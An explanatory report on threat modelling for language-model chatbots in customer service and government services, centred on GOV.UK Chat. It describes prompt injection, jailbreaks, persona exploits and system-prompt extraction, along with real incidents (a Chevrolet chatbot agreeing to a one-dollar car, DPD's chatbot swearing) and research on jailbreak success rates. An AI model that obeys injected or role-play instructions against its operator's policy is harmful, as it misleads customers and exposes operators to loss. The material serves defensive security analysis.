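# Threat modelling for language-model applications in customer service and government services

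## Language-model services and the practice of threat modelling

A language-model service is software that lets members of the public deal with a company or a government office in ordinary language, by chat or by phone. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Banks use such services to answer questions about card spending, and governments use them to explain benefits, fees and forms. A threat model of such a service is a structured account of what the service must protect, who might attack it and how, what harm an attack could do, and what the service's owners do about it. Threat modelling is older than language models, and engineers at Microsoft were doing it by about 1999. Most of the practice carries over to language-model services, but one old assumption fails, that a program can keep the commands it follows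 separate from the content it processes.

The model is only one part of the service. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, define an LLM system as a set of software components that may include a user interface, databases, connections to other programs and modules that process inputs and outputs. Any of these can fail because of ordinary software faults. They give the example of ChatGPT, which once leaked users' names, email addresses and payment addresses, without anyone having to trick the model, because of a fault in open-source software it depended on.

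### One question, start to finish

A customer writes to an online shop that her kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop is the operator, meaning the company or public body that runs the service and sets the model's instructions. Its staff have already written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's messages. The prompt might set the tone, restrict the topics, cap the size of a refund and list the cases that go to a human. Customers normally don't see it.

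Her message may first go through a guardrail, which checks text entering or leaving the model and can block it. If the message passes, the service performs retrieval, fetching documents or records and adding them to the text the model reads before it answers. Here it fetches the shop's policy on damaged goods. The model then receives the system prompt, the policy and her complaint together.

The model cannot access the order database itself, so before replying it may produce a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that requests an action from other software. A conventional program recognises the format, looks up the order and adds the result to the model's input text, perhaps with a note that the courier left about the delivery. The model then runs again on the longer text. A second tool call might issue the refund before the model writes its reply. The customer sees only her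 question and the final reply, which may pass through another guardrail before it reaches her.

Some operators skip the guardrails, and some let the model decide when to search, but almost any version of the service has several trust boundaries. These are points where data passes between parts of a system that warrant different levels of trust. The complaint crosses one because it comes from a stranger. The courier's note crosses another because an outsider wrote it, even though it comes from the shop's own database. The boundary between the model and the refund software is the easiest to overlook because both belong to the shop. An operator may therefore let the software carry out any request the model sends, even though the customer's words helped to produce it.

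### Why instructions and data arrive as one stream

A language model does not receive a file of commands and a separate file of material to work on. It receives a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software cuts text. Call the system prompt *s*, the retrieved documents *d* and the customer's message *u*. The service joins them end to end into one sequence *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token:

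P(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

The software picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The formula has no term for who wrote which part. Services put markers between the operator's text and the user's, and developers train models to give the operator's text more weight. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the extra weight is a tendency learned in training. This tendency usually holds, but nothing in the calculation enforces it.

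David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, bases a warning to web developers on this point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. For decades, careless websites pasted whatever a visitor typed into a form straight into a database query, so an attacker could type commands that the database would execute. Developers eventually got a proper fix in parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database so that it can never be interpreted as an instruction. The fix relies on a separation between instructions and data that already exists inside the database engine.

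A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prefer the operator's instructions, label outside material as data, or scan for suspicious text. These measures all help somewhat, but they rely on a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability. This is an expert's judgement about how current models work, and it does not prove that no one could design a model differently.

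Better labelling alone would leave another difficulty, because the shop wants the customer's message to steer the model. A service that treated "I want my money back" as inert data rather than a request for action would be useless. The operator therefore needs the model to follow some requests and refuse others, which requires a judgement about meaning and circumstances that a database never has to make.

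### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and persona exploits

People use several names for attacks on these services, and use them loosely. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Direct prompt injection is typed or spoken input from the user that makes the model depart from the operator's instructions, such as a customer's message that persuades a shop's model to ignore its refund cap.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material the model later reads, such as an email, a web page or a payment reference. David C gives the case of a recruiter whose system scores CVs with a language model. A candidate with no access to that system hides a line of text in the CV directing the model to approve it, and the model does so. In customer service, the person in the conversation may be honest and may be the victim, because the hostile text can come from somebody else.

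A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce output that its rules forbid. Many writers use the word only for attacks on rules that the developer trained into the model, such as a rule against helping with weapons, and use "prompt injection" for attacks on the application around the model. But Moia and colleagues found that the research literature often uses the two terms interchangeably, so figures from different studies may not be comparable.

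A persona exploit manipulates a model through roles. The attacker either gives the model a character to play, hoping the character will do what the service would refuse, or falsely claims an identity or authority, such as that of a supervisor or account holder.

These categories overlap because they are based on different properties of an attack. "Direct" and "indirect" describe the route by which the text reaches the model, "jailbreak" describes the kind of result the attacker wants, and "persona exploit" describes the technique. A user who assigns the model a role to get forbidden content from it is using a direct prompt injection, a jailbreak and a persona exploit in one message.

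A false claim of identity is unusual because it can succeed without the model departing from any instruction. Suppose the system prompt tells the model to help account holders, and a stranger gets help by claiming to be one. The model has followed the operator's wishes on a false premise, much as a call-centre worker might, and a defence that looks only for injected instructions would miss it.

A language model with access to tools can become what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. For example, a shop's model may send a refund to the wrong person even though the refund software works correctly and the model has permission to call it. Engineers can repair a classic confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable" one, so an operator can reduce the risk but not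 remove it.

### Three levels of service

How much a threat matters depends mostly on what the service can access. The same model might support both a travel advice page and a bank's payment system.

An answer-only service only gives information. America.gov, which the White House launched on 29 September 2026, is a large current example. Scribner (2026) reports in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* that users need no account and are promised answers drawn from official government websites, with links. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's shared purchasing and technology, runs the service on the models Grok and Gemini. Oberoi (2026) notes in *The US government now has an AI chatbot* that it can guide a person through an application but cannot file one. Britain's nearest equivalent is GOV.UK Chat, an experimental tool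 in the GOV.UK app, which the Government Digital Service covers in *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025).

A service that only answers questions can still take in text that neither its user nor its operator wrote. America.gov, for example, lets people upload PDFs that agencies have sent them and ask about the contents. Restrictions on subject matter can also be incomplete. When Axios tried one of the site's own suggested questions, about investing in a child's future, the site ruled out giving investment advice, then described what families typically do.

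An account-reading service can also see personal records. *Singapore banks up AI game in apps with expenses tracking* (Chee, 2026) reports that Trust Bank in Singapore has a chatbot in its banking app that answers customers' questions about their own card transactions. Someone who manipulated the chatbot could expose another customer's spending, but only if the bank's access controls let the chatbot retrieve that customer's records. Relying on the model to behave as intended is a poor substitute for those controls.

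An acting service can change things, as Meta's support assistant for Facebook and Instagram can when it helps with tasks such as password resets. David C suggests estimating the stakes by assuming that the attacker has direct access to whatever tools the model can call, and working out the worst they could do. The worst result from an answer-only service may be a wrong or embarrassing answer, which can still hurt someone who relies on it. If the service resets passwords or pays refunds, the attacker could steal accounts or money.

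Some institutions explicitly separate reading from acting. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), large US banks settled on the same rule within a single week. Under this rule, an outside AI agent, meaning a model-driven program that carries out tasks for a customer, may see the customer's accounts but may not move money on its own. The rule does not cover the banks' own assistants.

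Language-model services still face pressure to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Robles reports in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (2026) that America.gov is due to offer forms, applications and renewals by early 2027, and that an executive order requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March and found that 58% of those who use generative AI had used it to complete a task on their behalf, and that the figure was 74% among business customers. Gartner says many company chatbots are still built mainly to answer questions.

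### How widely operators use them

Operators' spending on AI has run well ahead of customers' enthusiasm for it. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in October 2025, and 91% reported pressure from executives to implement AI. In a survey of 199 leaders in April and May 2026, Gartner (2026) found that AI spending had risen 38% while total service budgets had grown 2%. Those leaders still rated live chat and phone as their most valuable channels, but expected generative-AI chatbots to overtake both within two years.

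A customer survey that Gartner published in July found no statistically significant change in the use of company chatbots since 2022, and people with a service problem were about three times as likely to turn to a third-party AI tool. A separate survey in the same release found that only 24% of service leaders could show positive financial returns across their AI uses. An operator whose chatbot use is flat and who cannot show a return has a reason to give the chatbot more to do, which in practice means giving it more tools.

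Figures for actual deployment are patchier. *KI-Agenten gewinnen im Schweizer Kundenservice an Boden* (Netzwoche, 2026) reports that more than a third of Swiss companies use AI agents in customer service, mainly to support human staff. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), found that 40% of large organisations worldwide were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. Organisations use these agents most often in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, so the increase is weak evidence about customer service.

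According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), the official US federal inventory listed 1,757 uses of AI in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025, across 56 agencies, and 1,818 of the 2025 uses were deployed or in pilot. Chatbots are among the leading uses, and Rea (2026), writing on an events company's blog, puts their number at 180 or more. Agencies also run chatbots for their own staff, so neither the inventory totals nor Rea's figure measures how many of these systems the public uses.

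### Four questions

Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines a threat as an action that can cause harm, though some people in security use the word for the attacker. The firm's founder, Adam Shostack, spent nearly a decade at Microsoft and reduced threat modelling to four questions, whose wording took shape between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) asks people not to change that wording.

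It opens with "What are we working on?" Teams often answer with a data-flow diagram, which shows what information moves where. For the shop, the diagram would show the route of the kettle complaint and mark the trust boundaries along it. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" leads a team to re-examine everything that already exists, when the parts under active work are the ones it can easily change. A shop that rents its model from another company, for example, cannot retrain the model, but it can rewrite the system prompt and decide which tools to connect.

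The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately broad. Executives worry about losses and bad publicity, engineers worry about technical faults, and the plain wording lets both contribute without arguing over what counts as a threat. Frameworks such as STRIDE and the OWASP lists add structure for those who want it. At the shop, answers might include a customer who persuades the model to exceed the refund cap, a courier's note with instructions hidden in it, and a stranger who obtains someone else's order history.

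The next question is "What are we going to do about it?" Shostack avoided the word "fix" because a team may also eliminate a risk by dropping a feature, transfer it to someone else, or accept it. In one of his examples, a team decides not to collect pictures of identity documents at sign-up because it would have to guard them for ever and never use them again. These alternatives matter more than usual with language models, because the shop cannot fix prompt injection the way a web developer can fix SQL injection. It can, however, enforce the refund cap in the payment software, where no chat message can change it, or remove the refund tool. David C suggests that a service that cannot tolerate the risk that remains after such measures may be a poor use for a language model.

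The last question is "Did we do a good job?" It began as a mechanical check on whether the team had drawn a diagram and found some threats. Shostack now takes it to cover both effectiveness and efficiency, and points to evidence that builds up over time, such as fewer or milder findings from outside testers and fewer incident reports. Some of his colleagues prefer "a good enough job", which suits beginners, but he worries that it draws attention away from the long run. Language-model services are especially exposed there, because an operator can swap the model or connect a new tool without changing anything the customer sees. For example, a threat model of America.gov at launch would not include fraudulent passport applications, because the site could not submit passport applications.

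## Mapping the service and its likely attackers

An analyst draws the service before listing threats to it, because people who start with the list tend to think only about the chat window. Under *Threat modelling*, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) guidance for its software teams, teams set out the architecture, data flows and trust boundaries before looking for threats. The diagram can be simple, but UKHSA's *Threat modelling deliverables* requires it to show the main components, the data stores, any outside parties, the boundaries between components and the sensitivity of the data.

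The Government Cyber Unit's *Secure by Design Example Threat Model*, last updated in March 2026, is a completed threat model for a fictional department. Its diagram marks 14 threat events, and a table sorts them under STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

GOV.UK Chat is a good real service to practise on because so much about it is public. The main source is *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published on 7 October 2025. Developers at the Government Digital Service (GDS), the part of DSIT that built Chat, have also put much of their technical documentation online. Outsiders, including attackers, can therefore draw most of the diagram.

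### Following a question through GOV.UK Chat

A user types a question into the GOV.UK app. According to *Support GOV.UK Chat*, a page for government engineers, the app sends the question through a proxy to the Chat application. This is the most obvious trust boundary, since the sender could be anyone. The application then checks the question for patterns that match common kinds of personal data, such as 16 digits in a row for a payment card number. If it finds a match, it rejects the question and tells the user.

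A name or a description of an illness has no fixed pattern for the check to detect, and DSIT acknowledges that personal data may get past it and reach the model. People do volunteer such data. Members of the public who commented on *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), a Government Digital Service blog post about plans for the service, disclosed so much personal information that staff edited several of the comments.

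A question that passes the check goes into an encrypted database, and the application reads it from there to prepare an answer. *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024) describes four programs that are still sensible to use as the boxes in a diagram, although GDS has since changed its model supplier. One interacts with users, another answers questions, another monitors GOV.UK pages for changes, and the last exports data for analysis.

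In the next step, retrieval, a small model converts the question into numbers that represent its meaning, and a search index finds passages of guidance with similar meanings. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. GDS excludes whole categories of document that are likely to contain personal data, which leaves about 100,000 pages. Software splits these into roughly 700,000 passages. Whenever a department publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends the new version to the index.

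The link between publishers and the index is a trust boundary that is easy to miss. The pages are official, but anyone who can publish on GOV.UK, or who steals a publisher's login, can change what the model reads. The public has no such route. The Government Digital Service's privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat*, states that Chat does not search external sites. America.gov, by contrast, accepts uploaded PDFs, so a diagram of that service would need another arrow coming in from outside.

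The passages and the question then go to Claude, Anthropic's model. It runs on Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service for models, inside a cloud account that GDS controls, and Anthropic cannot see the data. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the model also acts as a router. It reads the question and uses a tool call to choose from a fixed set of responses, such as returning a greeting, handling a request for advice or answering from guidance. A service can therefore make tool calls and still be answer-only. An attacker who steered this choice would get the wrong kind of reply but would not affect anyone's account.

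GOV.UK Chat has guardrails on both the user's question and the model's answer. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, one model call checks the question for signs of a jailbreak or an attempt to expose the system prompt. Another checks the draft answer for personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric, among other things, before the user sees it. GDS decided to add the answer check in 2024 because testers acting as attackers had exposed problems that the team didn't believe it could solve by rewriting prompts (*Output guardrails*, 2024). The design thus treats the model's draft as suspect and puts a trust boundary between the model and the user. The checks may not be fully reliable, since the models that run them also read text that the attacker influenced.

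An attacker's text can travel from a phone into tools that officials use. GDS keeps questions, answers and the individual model responses for 12 months, and groups each person's conversations using a code from their GOV.UK One Login, the government's sign-in system. Users can clear the history from their phones, but the copy on the server stays for the full period. Members of the AI team who have permission can read the log through a staff console, which also highlights malicious use, and the system records their access. GDS also analyses the data in BigQuery, a Google service, and departments have a separate web interface for testing Chat.

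### What the service has to protect

The log is the most sensitive asset on this map. People ask about benefits, visas and tax, and a year of one person's questions could reveal a lot about them even without a name attached. But a successful prompt injection should not expose the log. DSIT lists the model's inputs as user questions and passages of GOV.UK content, and *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) adds that Chat uses a person's earlier messages to interpret new ones. Neither source mentions access to other people's conversations. To steal the log, an attacker would probably have to attack the database, the console or the analytics copy by conventional means.

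The system prompts matter too. Government rules require new source code to be open. GDS published most of Chat's code but withheld the prompts. According to *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025), jailbreak testing had shown that the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. They also contained inflammatory examples of how Chat should not behave, which would have embarrassed GDS if published.

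A single bad answer can also damage the government's credibility. DSIT's record lists only two risks, jailbreaking and inaccurate answers. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, assessed jailbreaking with the Chat team, and a separate IT health check did the same. Both found Chat resilient overall but warned that nobody can guarantee every attempt will fail. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark. Many of the answers marked inaccurate covered only part of the question. Because one answer in ten falls short, a screenshot of a wrong answer is believable even if somebody manipulated the model or forged the image. GDS can check the log to see what Chat actually wrote.

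The transparency record lists only two risks, which is few for a system with this many parts. It leaves out theft of the log, tampering with the source pages and misuse of the console. The data protection assessment and two security reviews that GDS completed in September 2025 may well cover these. But the record is written for the public, and an operator who copied its risk section into a threat model would leave most of the diagram unexamined.

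GDS kept the stakes low by limiting what Chat can reach and do. Chat cannot reach services that other departments run, such as Universal Credit, or the information people supply when they apply for a passport. It makes no decisions and takes no actions. Under David C's test, which assumes that the attacker controls every tool the model can call, the attacker would control very little.

### What has changed since October 2025

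The record describes a four-week trial for at most 2,000 people, and 641 took part. GDS then opened Chat to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 without announcing it, and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). In Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* (2026), a post marking the app's first year, the minister responsible put downloads at over 600,000. According to the launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, users still have to sign in with One Login and opt in. But the people at the outer boundary, who were invited testers during the trial, now include almost anyone who can open an account.

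GOV.UK Chat has gained users but no new capabilities. In August, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described its answers as based only on GOV.UK guidance. Some pilot users had wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, which Chat does not support.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) roadmap page, *GOV.UK app*, lists a larger change for March 2027. With "agentic answers", the model will work in repeated steps, and users will see the start of an answer before the rest is ready. At present, the output guardrail checks the whole answer before releasing any of it. GDS has acknowledged that showing answers in pieces means redesigning some guardrails. The change will therefore move one of the main trust boundaries, although users will notice only that answers appear faster.

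According to the same page, driver and vehicle records are due in the app by March 2027. The plan does not connect them to Chat, but a later feature could, so a threat model should record that the two are separate. GDS also intends to explore a version of Chat for the web. If that version does not require a sign-in, an attacker could more easily send it thousands of messages.

### Adding records, an inbox, a telephone line or powers

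The map grows differently depending on what an operator connects.

| Addition | New assets | New trust boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Account records | Balances, claims, addresses, case histories | Between the signed-in person and everyone else's records; between the model and the records system |
| Email inbox | Private correspondence, including login codes and reset links | Between any outside sender and the text the model reads; between the model and outgoing mail |
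| Telephone line | Recordings, transcripts, spoken security answers | Between a caller and the identity the caller claims; between speech recognition and the model |
| Power to act | Money, entitlements, official documents, control of accounts | Between the model's request and the software that carries it out; between the service and wherever the result goes |

GOV.UK Chat uses sign-in to keep a person's conversations together, whereas a service that reads account records uses it to decide whose records to fetch. Ukraine's Diia.AI, an assistant on the state's online services portal, separates the model from personal data. According to Lviv IT Cluster's *Diia.AI* (2025), the model handles only an abstract request, and the portal's own system adds the personal data afterwards. A manipulated model then has no records to disclose, but the portal would still show the finished result to an impostor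 who had signed in as someone else.

If a model reads an inbox, anyone who can send to that inbox can write to the model without opening a conversation. GDS plans to explore a "government mailbox" for official correspondence. If only public bodies could send to it, far fewer senders could reach the model than through an ordinary email address.

GDS relies on links beneath each answer so that people can check it against the source, but a telephone service can't offer callers this safeguard. The operator also has to decide what counts as proof of identity when it has only a voice and a phone number.

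Diia.AI can also take actions. When someone requests an income certificate, the assistant fills in the data and sends the document to the person's email address and portal account, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *A year of AI-driven transformation*. People had obtained more than 6,000 certificates this way by March 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. The phone version also lets people pay traffic fines, as described in the ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile*. People who rely on someone else's income certificate have a stake in the system even if they never use it. The email address on file is also worth attacking because the certificate is sent there.

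Britain is moving in the same direction. *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* announced plans to trial agents that fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments. According to HTN's *DSIT partners with Anthropic on AI assistant* (2026), the planned GOV.UK assistant will remember people between visits, so its memory is another asset to protect. GDS is also experimenting with ways to pass users from Chat to a department's own AI agent. That would create a boundary between two models, and the department would have to decide how far to trust what it received from Chat.

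### Who attacks, and what they can reach

Pranksters want an answer worth sharing, and they need only the chat box to get it. In *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), a post about jailbreaking, the Government Digital Service (GDS) reassured the public that harmful output would appear only to people who deliberately forced it. That is fair for ordinary users, but pranksters force such output so that they can share screenshots of it with other people. The pilots recorded 508 jailbreak attempts. GDS published no breakdown by motive, so the total could include bored users, security researchers and people with worse intentions.

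A political opponent or a hostile state might want the same embarrassing answer, but to make a government appear to have said something false or offensive. States may also want to obtain citizens' records or disable a service. Ukraine's ministry states in *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026) that the country is among hackers' top five targets worldwide. This is a reason to include state attackers in a threat model of Diia.AI, but it is weak evidence because the claim comes from an announcement promoting the security of Ukraine's services and does not describe an attack through a chatbot.

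Some people only want a language model that somebody else pays for. Brejlová, in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery*, describes a conference demonstration in Prague by Chema Alonso, a security researcher and a vice-president at Cloudflare, an internet company. Alonso used the customer chatbot of a website about comics. It refused a plain request for programming help, but complied when he disguised the request as part of a question about comics. He also showed that an attacker could offer the chatbot's capacity to other users, and used it to get a biscuit recipe, a short science-fiction story and more programming help, all of which the operator would pay for. Alonso thinks this would attract criminals looking for AI tools, and says the trick works fairly often. One demonstration doesn't establish how common the abuse is. GOV.UK Chat would be a poor choice for it because users must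 sign in, the chatbot is restricted to guidance, and the average wait in the pilots was 10.7 seconds.

Fraudsters want money, or documents and decisions they can turn into money. A service that only answers questions offers them almost nothing, since the guidance is already public, but they become the main concern when a service can pay refunds or issue certificates. Account thieves want control of somebody's account, so a support assistant that helps with password resets is a natural target. They may have the victim's personal details from an earlier data breach, or they may live in the same house, such as a relative with access to the victim's unlocked phone. GDS suggests that people who share a device may want to clear their Chat history.

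If the service reads material from outside, attackers can steal data without talking to it. Brejlová notes that MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, this year added an entry for planting instructions in content that an AI agent processes, so that the agent uses its own connections to send data out of the organisation.

Insiders are already past the outer boundaries. At GOV.UK Chat they include the AI team, who can read the log; departmental staff with access to the test interface; and everyone who can publish guidance. Some might want to look up a person they know, and others might do damage by accident. The console's permissions and access records suggest that the designers considered misuse by staff, but they are not evidence that any has occurred.

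Suppliers are more likely to give attackers a way in, or to fail, than to attack the service themselves. GOV.UK Chat depends on Amazon for hosting, Anthropic for the model and Google for analysis. Hersey (2025) pointed out that a project linked to Britain's ambitions for technological independence had produced a chatbot based entirely on American technology and hosted in Ireland. Keeping the model in a government-controlled account limits what Anthropic can see, but GDS still depends on Amazon to keep that account secure and on Anthropic for the model's behaviour. A supplier can cause harm without being hostile, as when an ordinary software fault caused the ChatGPT leak.

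## Manipulation by the person in the conversation

Pranksters, fraudsters and people who want free use of a language model can all start by typing a direct prompt injection into the chat box. The injection may be an order, a story or a lie about who is writing, and it need not look technical. Some of the people who send one began as ordinary customers with a missing parcel.

Some people who manipulate the chatbot want a forbidden answer, such as an insult to the company or advice that the service is supposed to withhold. Others want a false promise, typically of a price or a refund, which they can later present as the company's commitment. Some want the system prompt because it shows them which rules to get round. Others want free use of the model for tasks unrelated to the service, as Alonso demonstrated with the comics website's chatbot.

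### Why the operator's instructions can lose

A model processes the operator's instructions and the customer's message as one stream of text, so the message can override the instructions. This doesn't explain why the override happens in only some conversations.

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) gives two more specific causes. The IBM group tested models that worked as airline and shop assistants under written policies. The first cause is that developers train models to be helpful and comply with requests, so a customer who asks for a forbidden refund is asking for the kind of behaviour that training rewarded. The second is that in a long conversation, the policy is much further back in the text than the customer's latest message.

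The group tried a remedy for each cause. They told the models that the policy outranked everything else and marked it off with special tags, but the models did not follow this ranking consistently. Repeating the relevant parts of the policy before every reply worked better, which fits the idea that models give too little weight to text that appeared much earlier. Neither remedy stopped an attacker who kept trying.

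Some requests succeed without conflicting with the system prompt, because it can't cover everything a user might ask for. Where it has no rule, the model tends to help.

### The Chevrolet and DPD chatbots

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, when he noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), he simply asked it for a computer program and it wrote one. His screenshots spread, and strangers began competing to get the chatbot off its subject, with one getting it to recommend a Ford.

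The most famous result was a false promise to sell a car for one dollar. VentureBeat's *A Chevy for $1?* reports that Chris Bakke, a developer, got the chatbot to accept that price for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, which had a starting list price of $58,195. Bakke had first told the model how to word its agreement, including an assurance that the offer was binding, and the model repeated that wording. The flaw was that a customer could dictate text that appeared as the dealership's own.

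The offer of a Tahoe was not legally binding, as Landymore also notes in *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1*. Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, switched it off on the Watsonville dealership's website, and other dealerships with similar trouble began disabling theirs. Aharon Horwitz, Fullpath's chief executive, estimated that several hundred dealers used the product. The company also had to go through its logs and release an update that bans pranksters automatically. None of these accounts gives a financial cost for the episode.

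In a statement quoted in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, Fullpath counted more than 3,000 attempts over the weekend and maintained that the chatbot had thwarted every one and had never shared dealership data. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the screenshots, unless Fullpath meant only attempts to extract data. But the screenshots are also misleading, because people post the attempts that work. Business Insider reviewed some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused silly requests and insisted on talking about cars.

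A similar incident happened a month later at DPD, a European parcel delivery firm. Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician, was trying to find a parcel, and when the chatbot could neither help nor put him through to a person, he started to play with it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* that he asked for a joke and then for a poem about how bad the chatbot was. The chatbot told him that it was not allowed to swear, but swore when he asked again. It also called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. One post about the exchange had 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*.

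DPD blamed an error after a system update the previous day and disabled the AI part of the chat. The chatbot seemed to be back online by the following Monday, four days after Beauchamp's post. DPD lost a few days of automated chat, though its human staff still answered customers, and it was mocked a good deal, while Beauchamp still didn't have his parcel. If DPD's explanation is right, the update weakened a restraint that had held for years, and customers found out before the company did. An operator that tests its chatbot only at launch would also have missed the change.

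Neither company had to honour what its chatbot wrote. BMW Toronto honoured its chatbot's offer in a later case that involved no manipulation. The chatbot offered a customer $27,162.79 to buy back his car, and the dealership withdrew the offer, then honoured it after the broadcaster CBC started asking questions, according to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*. Carscoops puts the pricing mistake at $7,000 and adds that the customer had not known he was dealing with an AI. An offer that a reasonable person would believe is much harder to disown than a one-dollar Tahoe, so plausible false promises probably deserve more attention in a threat model than absurd ones.

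### Getting hold of the system prompt

Obtaining the system prompt helps an attacker decide what to try next, though this alone harms no one. *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration* (Akdag), a poster at the security conference DEF CON 34, describes an authorised test of a live support chatbot. A visitor with a web browser and no login could extract the complete system prompt, details of the infrastructure behind the chatbot and the internal descriptions of its tools. Akdag attributes this to five design failures that the attacker used in turn, without needing a conventional software exploit. The case shows that such disclosure happens in live services, but it can't show how often, because security researchers publish the tests that succeed.

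Tool descriptions are probably the worst part of a prompt to leak, because an attacker can learn from them what the model can do to other systems. Leaked instructions about tone are mostly embarrassing.

The IBM experiments give a rough measure of how much knowing the rules helps an attacker. Nakash and colleagues built an attacker from several cooperating models, which read the airline's policy and planned a deception around it. It obtained the forbidden action it sought in 70% of runs. When the researchers removed the component that picked out the relevant parts of the policy, the rate fell to 55%. Airlines publish many of their rules, so they gain less from secrecy than the Government Digital Service, which withheld GOV.UK Chat's prompts after jailbreak testing. Either kind of operator can limit the damage from a leaked prompt by writing it as if users will read it and by keeping passwords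 and other secrets out of it.

### Giving the model a character whose rules differ

In one kind of persona exploit, the user asks the model to play a character who would not refuse. Training pushes the model to follow instructions and keep a character consistent, but also to refuse certain requests, and here a refusal would break the character. If the push towards consistency is stronger, the model answers as the character would.

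In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) tested whether adopting a persona made the leading chatbots of the time produce harmful content. They listed 43 categories of content that developers block. For each category, GPT-4 wrote one request, five personas likely to comply with it, and three prompts to establish each persona. The researchers collected three replies per prompt, which gave 45 per category and 1,935 per model. A separate run of GPT-4 judged whether each reply was harmful.

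| Model | Harmful replies without a persona | Harmful replies with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

These figures are probably too low, since the judge missed about a third of the harmful replies in a sample that the researchers labelled by hand. They are also three years old, and newer models have long since replaced the ones tested.

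For anyone running a customer service, the experiment's set-up matters more than its age. Shah and colleagues put the persona in the system prompt for GPT-4 and Vicuna, which a customer cannot write. Claude 2 did not support system prompts, so they put the persona in the user's message. Claude 2 had the highest rate of harmful completions of the three, but it also had no operator instructions that might have countered the persona. None of the three results measures what happens when a customer's persona conflicts with one set by the operator.

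A possible explanation for why personas work at all comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. A model first learns to continue text by every kind of character, and later training then teaches it to play one in particular, the helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues looked for this assistant inside three openly available models. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average internal activity while it answered 240 questions under five different descriptions of each role. They then took the difference

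*v* = *a* − *r*

where *a* is the average activity when the model answers as itself and *r* is the average across the roles. The result *v* is a direction in the model's internal activity, and the position of any reply along it gives a measure of how far the model is behaving as the assistant.

When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from the assistant end, the model took on other identities more readily. Pushing it towards that end made persona jailbreaks less successful. Because they changed the activity directly, these results are better evidence of causation than a correlation would be. The researchers conclude that training steers models towards the assistant persona but ties them to it only loosely. They tested three models of moderate size, and larger commercial models may stay in the role more reliably.

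In the experiments in *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona initially complied with more harmful requests than models without one, but also refused more harmless ones. A customer-service model in the same state would be easier to abuse and more annoying to honest people.

All of this work concerns general chatbots. Nakash and colleagues tested an airline assistant that could look up and change bookings, which is much closer to a real service. They gave it 20 requests that the airline's policy forbade and tried each request four times with each approach. GPT-4o played both the assistant and the attacker.

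| Attacker's approach | Runs in which the assistant took the forbidden action |
|---|---|
| Stock role-play jailbreak | 35% |
| Plain request, no tactics | 42.5% |
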